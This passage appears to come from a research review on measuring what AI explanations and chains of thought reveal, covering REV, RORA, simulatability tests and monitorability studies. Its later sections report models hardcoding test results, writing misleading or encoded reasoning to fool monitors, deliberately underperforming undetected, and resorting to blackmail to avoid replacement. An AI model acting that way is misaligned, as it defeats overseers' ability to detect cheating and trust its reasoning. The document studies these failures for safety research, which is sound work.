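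Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, put the restated answer into the baseline. For every question they built an empty explanation b by combining the question and the answer into one sentence. The mushroom sentence in the table is one of theirs. They then trained two language models to name the answer y, one (g′) from b alone and the other (g) from b and the real explanation r:

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

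This is conditional usable information for a single example, with the empty explanation as the baseline.

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6. The probability is below 1, even though b contains the word, because g′ receives neither the original question nor the answer options and has to infer which part of b was the answer. If the good explanation raises the probability to 0.9, it scores log(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41 nats. The empty explanation repeats b and scores zero. The leaking one adds only a word that b already contains, so it should score close to zero.

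Text that mentions the answer without explaining it can also get a low REV score. In one example, the question is how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, and the answer is "bark". A human explanation that described a bark as the cry of a dog scored 2.11, while "Bark is covering", a sentence from a collection of general facts, scored −4.37. Over 250 questions, such sentences averaged 0.26 and the human explanations averaged 1.14.

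Chen and colleagues point out that REV can give a high score to an explanation for a wrong answer, as long as the explanation supports that answer with new information. A high score does not mean that the explanation is true or that the answer is right.

### Removing the leaked words

The empty explanation can be too strong a baseline. If the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the empty explanation "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already gives the answer, so no other explanation can add to it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this problem and also reports that an explanation that merely repeated the question got a REV score of 0.436, the highest average REV score in the paper. This is probably because comparing the question with the empty explanation shows which word is the answer.

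RORA uses the question X as the baseline, as a human reader would, and tries to remove the leaked part R_L from the explanation R:

RORA = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X).

Nobody can cleanly cut the leaked part out of a sentence, so Jiang and colleagues train an evaluator to ignore it.

1. Train a very simple classifier to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and flag the words it relies on most. A simple classifier can't follow an argument, so it relies on giveaways.
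2. For each possible answer, make a copy of the explanation in which a language model refills the flagged words to suit that answer. "The answer is refrigerator" might become "The answer is pantry".
3. Train the evaluator on all the copies, always with the original answer as the correct one. A penalty pushes it toward rules that work equally well on every set of copies. The flagged words no longer point to the right answer, so it learns to ignore them.
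4. Train a second evaluator on the question alone, and average log p(y | question, explanation) − log p(y | question) over the original explanations.

Suppose the question alone gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4, and the good explanation raises it to 0.8. The good explanation then scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. The empty and leaking explanations leave the probability near 0.4 and score about zero.

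Jiang and colleagues wrote empty and leaking explanations for whole datasets and compared them with human-written ones. The scores are averages over many questions, and the scales differ between methods, so only the order within each cell matters.

| Method | Five answer options: good / empty / leaking | True or false: good / empty / leaking |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.365 / 0.425 / 0.506 | 0.024 / 0.131 / undefined |
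| REV | 0.284 / 0.013 / −0.010 | −0.038 / −0.005 / 0.147 |
| RORA | 1.30 / 0.325 / 0.025 | 0.115 / 0.043 / 0.038 |

LAS ranks the good explanations last on both datasets. It is undefined for the leaking explanations on true-or-false questions because all of them leak, which leaves the non-leaking group empty. REV ranks the explanations correctly when there are five options but not on true-or-false questions, while RORA ranks them correctly on both datasets. RORA's correct ranking depends on removing the leaked words. Without that step, RORA is ordinary conditional usable information with the question as the baseline, and on the true-or-false questions the good explanations scored 0.121 and the leaking ones 0.673.

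RORA's scores for single explanations also agreed better with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV. But RORA depends on the simple classifier catching the leaks. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283 on the true-or-false questions, more than twice the score of the human ones. The human explanations only list relevant facts, so GPT-4's may be better, but they may also give away the answer in ways that the classifier misses.

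REV and RORA measure how well a text supports an answer, so a person who has never used the target model could write an explanation that scores highly on both. These metrics can filter out useless explanations, but they don't show whether an explanation helps anyone predict the model.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Leakage is much less of a problem if the reader already knows the model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to a different one. The test by Mayne and colleagues, described earlier, works this way. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that explanations deliver. It is negative if the explanations make the reader's predictions worse.

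The study used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age. All the questions come from the datasets, so the combinations of features are realistic. Eighteen target models answered the questions, and five other language models acted as readers. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the readers.

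| Target model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

On average, explanations helped for all eighteen models, but how much they helped varied widely by topic. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes records and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so readers would have predicted that model better without its explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men, which contradicts that explanation.

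Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. The count can include cases where the readers would also have been wrong without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have done no harm.

The gain also depends on the reader. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. That is about 34% of the possible improvement for the weaker reader and 23% for the stronger one. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them, although it was tested on a smaller sample. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that none of their readers was among the strongest models available, and a better reader might gain even less.

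Part of the benefit may have little to do with the particular target model. Without explanations, readers expected the model to change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues reasonably interpret the drop as explanations correcting readers' errors, but a single sentence saying that small changes to the input often leave the answer the same might also correct some of them. Adding that sentence to the baseline would show how much of the gain depends on an explanation.

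### Explanations borrowed from other models

The swap test described earlier, in which readers get an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer, addresses part of this concern. Mayne and colleagues ran it for five model families. A model's own explanations always did better, but by at most about four percentage points of NSG, for the GPT-5 family, and by only 1.7 for Gemma 3. Explanations from other models produced between 88% and 95% of the gain.

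One case shows where the remaining few points can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the new question, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models disagreed. All five readers predicted the target model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's. They learned from the target's explanation which factor mattered most in its prediction, which they couldn't have learned from its single answer.

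Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They note that Gemma 3 models had an advantage even though they don't write hidden reasoning that they could consult when explaining an answer. But that advantage was small, and it fell to 0.8 points when the comparison included smaller models.

The test is also a weak measure of how well an outsider could explain the target. Each borrowed explanation is another model's justification of its own answer, so it wasn't written to explain the target. An outsider's explanation based on a few dozen of GPT-5.2's answers might have included how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company. And anyone can get the model's own explanations by prompting it, so their content isn't privileged in Li and colleagues' sense.

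### Readers that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues studied a setting in which explanations seemed to make very little difference. The target models were text classifiers, including one that assigns occupations to biographies. Language models served as the readers. They saw example texts with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on new texts. The explanations were concepts found inside the classifier (some by an SAE), importance scores for each word, or written justifications.

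Some readers got no examples and no explanations, only a description of the task and the class names. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is surprising because the test contained equal numbers of texts that the classifier got right and texts that it got wrong. If a reader matches a share c of the classifier's right answers and a share e of its errors, its score is

0.5c + 0.5e.

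A reader that always gives the correct class has c = 1 and e = 0, so it scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires e = 1.4 − c, and c can't exceed 1, so e must be at least 0.4. These readers therefore made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without ever having seen the classifier, probably because both misjudge the same texts. If a surgeon's biography reads like a physician's, for example, the reader and the classifier may both answer "physician".

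Explanations produced small gains for three of the four readers, but the pattern reversed for Llama-3.1-8B. The content of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. For one group of medical occupations, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on that group.

Poché and colleagues suggest that readers mostly solve the classification task themselves and largely ignore the explanation. They present this as a hypothesis, since the explanations may instead have contained little useful information. The clearest gains came on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the hypothesis because those texts are harder for readers to classify. Explicitly telling readers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. All the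 readers were models with at most 15 billion parameters that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

The much larger gains that Mayne and colleagues found don't necessarily conflict with this. A reader can guess the occupation of a biography's author from the text, but can't tell from a short profile whether an employee will quit. To predict the model's answer in that case, the reader has to know how the model weighs pay against time at the company, which an explanation can supply.

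When class names are hidden to stop readers from solving the task themselves, readers have to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". The most useful thing an explanation can then do is reveal which class is which. This is why the leakage baseline described earlier, which only names the predicted class, beat all the other concept methods. Its explanation of a Class_0 prediction is the word "surgeon", and a reader that knows this can go back to classifying the biographies itself. Hiding the class names in the explanations too wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words such as "teeth" would still identify the dentists.

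The better fix is probably to give readers the list of classes in both conditions, just as Mayne and colleagues give the model's answer in both. Poché and colleagues also recommend testing more of the classifier's errors and choosing tasks that readers can't easily solve from what they already know.

### When the model itself becomes easier to predict

Training can change the measured gain even if the explanations stay the same. *Self-CTRL* asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write rules for how it handles sensitive requests, such as those about privacy or discrimination. It then trained the model in one of two ways. Explanation training changed the rules to fit the model's behavior, and behavior training changed the behavior to fit the rules. The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. In this table, the accuracies with the rules are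 derived from the other two columns.

| Version of the model | Accuracy without rules (%) | Accuracy with rules (%) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0 | about 71 | −0.09 |
| After explanation training | 73.2 | about 95 | 0.81 |
| After behavior training | 78.5 | about 72 | −0.29 |

Explanation training clearly succeeded. The new rules removed most of the reader's errors, while the model was no easier to predict without the rules. Behavior training also slightly improved the predictions of the reader with the rules, although the NSG alone makes it look harmful. The NSG fell from −0.09 to −0.29 because the reader without the rules improved more. This left less room for improvement, so the same loss also lowers the score more.

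*Self-CTRL* plausibly attributes the lower NSG to the vagueness of the original rules. Training the model to follow them mostly made it behave like any well-behaved assistant, which a reader can predict without being told anything. The same training reduced successful attacks on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, so a developer would be wrong to reject the training because of the lower NSG. The paper adds that some of the fall may be real, if the model follows its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

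An explanation also has almost nothing to predict when the model responds to nearly every request the same way. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, it complied with nearly every training request. A vague rule about refusals fitted that behavior as well as a precise one, so training did little to favor the precise rule. The researchers recommend including enough requests that the model refuses and enough that it complies with.

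## Chain of thought: what it reveals beyond the prompt and the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can affect the answer, unlike the justifications in the previous section, which came afterward. The model also samples its reasoning, so the reasoning can show which way a particular run went when the prompt leaves that open, as the first section explained.

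### Prompt, reasoning, output and property

Anwar and colleagues describe a run with four variables: the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O, and the property Y that someone wants to monitor, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The model samples Z given X, then O given X and Z. Y depends only on X and O. A prompt-only monitor predicts Y from X, a reasoning monitor predicts it from X and Z, and an output monitor predicts it from X and O.

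The first section gave their limit on how much more accurate an ideal reasoning monitor can be than an ideal prompt-only one:

δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

If the reasoning holds 0.02 nats of information about Y beyond the prompt, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The proof gets this limit by adding up the changes in probability across all possible values of Y. But when one value becomes more likely, the others become less likely by the same total, so half the sum is enough and the limit falls to 10 points.

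Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. If the prompt gives no clue about a yes-or-no property, the reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. By the same formula, 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) allows about 60% accuracy, which matches the lower limit.

### Informative about the output, useless for the property

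Because Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the information that the reasoning holds about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

A chain of thought must carry information about the model's output to improve monitoring, but that information doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose a model's reasoning settles which of eight equally likely layouts its program will have, and the model uses each layout as often for honest programs as for cheating ones. The reasoning then carries 3 bits about the output but none about cheating, so it doesn't help a monitor detect cheating.

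To estimate I(O; Z | X), Anwar and colleagues sample 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. For an output o that followed reasoning z, they compute

Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [(1/16) Σₖ π(o | zₖ, x)],

where π is the probability the model gives to the output. The first term is the output's log-likelihood given its own reasoning. The second is the log of its average likelihood over all 16 chains of thought, including its own.

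If 11 of the 16 chains of thought for the ambiguous biography from the first section lead to "nurse" and 5 to "doctor", each with certainty, a "nurse" output scores log(16/11) = 0.37 nats and a "doctor" output scores log(16/5) = 1.16 nats. The average is 0.62 nats, close to the 0.61 nats (0.88 bits) for a model that outputs "nurse" in 70% of runs.

The score is highest when the output has zero probability under each of the other 15 chains of thought. The average likelihood is then a sixteenth of the likelihood under the output's own chain, so the score is log 16, or about 2.8 nats. The exact text of a long program could share far more information with the reasoning, but the estimate can't exceed this maximum. Anwar and colleagues also divide each score by the length of the output, which makes their published values much smaller. Some of their averages are negative, which mutual information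 can't be, so the values are best used to compare training runs.

### Reasoning that copies the answer, or hides it

A chain of thought that contains the whole answer predicts it very well, much as a rationale that leaks the answer does. The copied answer is a useful early warning for a monitor that has to decide before the model acts, but it adds nothing for a reader who already has the output.

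Anwar and colleagues used their estimate as a reward in training, so they checked whether models had learned to copy the output into the chain of thought. In coding, no chain of thought contained the complete output. In mathematics, 76% did, compared with 84% after training on correct answers alone. Both shares are high because people and models usually state a result before repeating it as the final answer. The reward increased copying only in a third task, translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, where the share rose from 0% to 53%. Deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any task.

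Copying also doesn't always raise the score. If all 16 runs end in the same answer, each chain of thought predicts it equally well and the score is zero. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that it would be rewarded for reasoning that makes the answer predictable, 55% of its chains of thought repeated the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. The estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, a difference they don't consider meaningful.

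Another weakness of the estimate is that it uses the target model's own probabilities. In one experiment, a small model had to solve equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. One of five runs with the information reward ended in encoded reasoning that the monitor nearly always rejected. That run had by far the highest information estimate, though the model also became much worse at the equations. The reasoning was informative to the model that wrote it but contained very little usable information for the monitor.

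### The coding and mathematics experiments

In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. In the coding task, the model saw two tests and earned its reward by passing them, so it could cheat by returning the two expected results. A hidden third test exposed this. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. A second copy of Qwen read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

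The researchers compared three setups. The first rewarded only passing the task, the second also rewarded looking honest to the monitor, and the third added the information reward to those two. The last column here is derived from the cheating rate.

| Task and rewards | Outputs that cheat (%) | Monitor is right (%) | Always giving the commoner verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task | 95.7 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
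| Coding: task and monitor | 72.0 | 28.5 | 72.0 |
| Coding: task, monitor and information | 11.9 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics: task | 99.1 | 31.9 | 99.1 |
| Mathematics: task and monitor | 96.9 | 6.4 | 96.9 |
| Mathematics: task, monitor and information | 1.3 | 94.3 | 98.7 |

Training with the information reward raised the share of outputs that really solved the task from 25% to 71% in coding and from 1% to 19% in mathematics, compared with training on the task and monitor rewards.

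The experiments also show how reasoning can become misleading. When trained only on the task reward, the coding model openly wrote that it would hardcode the results. After training against the monitor, it described a general method for removing nested items from a list, then wrote a program that returned the two expected results. In mathematics, the reasoning misled the monitor even though training did not reward this.

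But the monitor's accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning added information. In five of the six rows, someone who knew only whether cheating was common could be right more often than the monitor by giving the same verdict every time. In the sixth, the monitor led by less than a point. The monitor's accuracy recovered largely because the model stopped cheating, which made "not cheating" usually the right verdict. To measure what the reasoning adds, the researchers would need to report how many cheating outputs the monitor catches and how many honest ones it flags, along with the same figures for a monitor that sees only the prompt.

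Ratings of how good the reasoning looks also don't measure what it reveals beyond the prompt and the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Anwar and colleagues applied both ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The mathematics model trained against the monitor scored 3.95 for legibility and 3.27 for coverage, yet the monitor that read its reasoning was right only 6.4% of the time.

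### Why two baselines are needed

Whether reasoning adds anything depends on what the reader already has. In the ambiguous biography example, the reasoning helps a reader who has only the prompt predict whether the advice will be for a nurse. It adds nothing for a reader who also has the advice, because the advice already shows whether it is for a nurse.

The right baseline is the prompt alone for a monitor that can stop the model before it acts, and the prompt plus the output for a person who reviews a finished transcript. Beyond the second baseline, the reasoning Z adds I(Y; Z | X, O) of information about Y, which is zero under Anwar and colleagues' assumption that Y depends only on the prompt X and the output O. They also prove that an ideal output monitor is at least as accurate as an ideal reasoning monitor.

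Reasoning can still beat this stronger baseline in two ways. First, real monitors are not ideal, and a sentence describing a shortcut is easier to understand than 300 lines of code that implement it. Anwar and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which reasoning monitors did better than output monitors. Second, the output may not contain enough information to determine the property. If a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills, its wrong answers can look identical to honest mistakes, and only the reasoning might reveal why the model gave them.

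### Monitors with and without the reasoning

OpenAI published its own set of evaluations, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), in December 2025. The paper defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. Its tests cover outcomes (such as whether the model cheated), process (such as whether the model used a particular theorem) and influence (whether something in the prompt changed the answer).

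OpenAI now reports results for monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or the full context. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that all leading developers do this. Google DeepMind reports a similar three-way comparison, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without reasoning on a sabotage test. The companies use different tasks and measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

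The full-context monitor's score minus the action-only monitor's score measures what the reasoning adds. Comparing the reasoning-only monitor with the action-only one can hide this contribution, as subtracting separate scores did for probes. Davies and Bearman point out that a shrinking gap could mean either that the reasoning has become less useful or that action-only monitoring has improved.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the opposite change in models that run the same layers several times for each token. Action-only monitors did much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning, and on some tasks the gap widened as the number of loops increased. In several examples, the final answers became shorter and stopped mentioning the cue in the prompt that had influenced them, while the reasoning still mentioned it. The gap probably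 widened because the answers became less informative rather than because the reasoning became more informative.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which gave open models misleading hints, reports a similar difference. A monitor reading only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, and more than 90% for two of the models. In 0.5% of cases, the answer mentioned the hint but the reasoning didn't. These figures compare what the two texts contain. They don't directly measure what a monitor would gain from reading the reasoning, because a monitor that sees the hint in the prompt and a matching answer might suspect the influence without any acknowledgment.

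In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Detecting the hint's influence in these cases would require a method that doesn't rely on the model's own words, as would detecting the unvoiced suspicions of being tested that natural language autoencoders described.

Recent models may also be revealing less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting significantly lower full-context monitorability at most output lengths.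 Full-context monitors also see the model's actions, so access to the actions evidently did not make up for what the reasoning left out.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In a single run, nobody can tell for certain whether a detail in the prompt changed the answer. Over many runs it is possible to estimate how often it must have. Suppose a model treats the user as a nurse in 80% of runs when the biography gives the name Maria, and in 40% when the name is removed. Then the name must have mattered in at least

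R = (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5

of the runs that ended in "nurse". If the reasoning acknowledges the name's influence in only 5% of those runs, the score is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. A score of 1 means that the reasoning acknowledges the influence at least as often as it must have occurred.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) derive this score in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* and show that it matches the one OpenAI uses for influence. They wanted to test an argument from earlier work that models leave influences out of their reasoning only when they don't need to reason and are just rationalizing an answer they already had. According to this argument, a monitor can rely on the reasoning when the model needs it to reach its answer.

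They therefore looked for questions that the model could not answer without reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to pick one of ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately. They then removed one item from the record and compared the rates of correct answers with and without it, estimating each rate from 1,000 sampled chains of thought.

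The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an item called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor, so both scores were close to zero. On a second medical task with 48 possible conditions, the scores for age and sex were also well below 1. The language model that judged the reasoning matched human labels 93% to 95% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the result.

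This is good evidence that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still leave out something that shaped it, as the split between output and property information allows in theory. But the experiments cover only harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters. The score also ignores false alarms, so a model that listed every item in the record as influential would get a perfect 1. OpenAI pairs its score with a measure of false alarms. Bürger and colleagues leave this out because a removal experiment can't rule out that an item influenced the model's other answers.

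### Cutting, editing and resampling

Researchers can remove an item from the prompt to test whether the reasoning mentions that item's influence on the answer. To test whether the model uses the reasoning, they have to change the reasoning. Both approaches became common in 2023. Turpin and colleagues put biases into prompts and found that chains of thought rarely mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues altered the chains of thought, for example by rewording them. If performance drops when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, the model was using something in the exact wording that an ordinary reader would miss.

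*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies such a test to one step at a time. It slightly changes the numbers in a step, stops the reasoning there and asks the model for its final answer. It does this both with the earlier steps intact and with their numbers changed too, because the model may be able to reach the answer from intact earlier steps alone. A step that barely affects the answer counts as decorative.

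But reasoning is repetitive, so a step can seem irrelevant to the answer only because another step repeats it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted or altered single steps, including important ones, and in the vast majority of cases this made no meaningful difference because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

When an idea is deleted from a chain of thought, the model may write it again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model continue from the point of the change many times, resample until the idea is gone, and only then measure the effect on the output. In scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did. A monitor might still find those sentences useful as a warning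 sign, but deleting them would not make the model much safer.

The researchers also studied hints that changed the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. These hints had a small effect at many points in the reasoning. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint partway through, because the hint had already influenced the text the model had written.

Bürger and colleagues found something similar for the thyroid records. They took reasoning that the model had written when the record lacked an item, such as the patient's sex, and forced an answer at 20 evenly spaced points to find where the model had settled on a diagnosis. At that point they added the item to the record but kept the reasoning and its stored internal state unchanged. Adding the patient's sex shifted the answer by only about 7% of that item's full effect, and adding the thyroxine item shifted it by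 about 14%. So most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't acknowledge it.

### When a rationalization is informative

Suppose the model begins its reasoning about the ambiguous biography by randomly sampling either "As a nurse" or "As a doctor". Those words determine its advice. The model then adds a paragraph about night shifts and drug rounds that fits whichever job came up.

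That paragraph passes the information test because a reader can learn from it alone which job the advice will assume, which resolves up to 0.88 bits of uncertainty left by the prompt. But it fails the intervention test because the advice stays the same when a researcher deletes the paragraph or replaces the night shifts with something else. The opening words had already determined the advice.

A rationalization can help a real reader even when the model gives the same answer on every run. If the model always treats Maria as a nurse, I(Y; Z | X) is zero, because an ideal monitor knows the model and can predict the answer from the prompt. A reader who doesn't know about this tendency can still learn from the reasoning what the answer will be, even if the reasons it gives are misleading.

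Reasoning can also pass the intervention test and add nothing beyond the prompt. A model may need its written steps to multiply two long numbers, so that changing one digit in them makes the answer wrong, but anyone with a calculator can get the product from the prompt.
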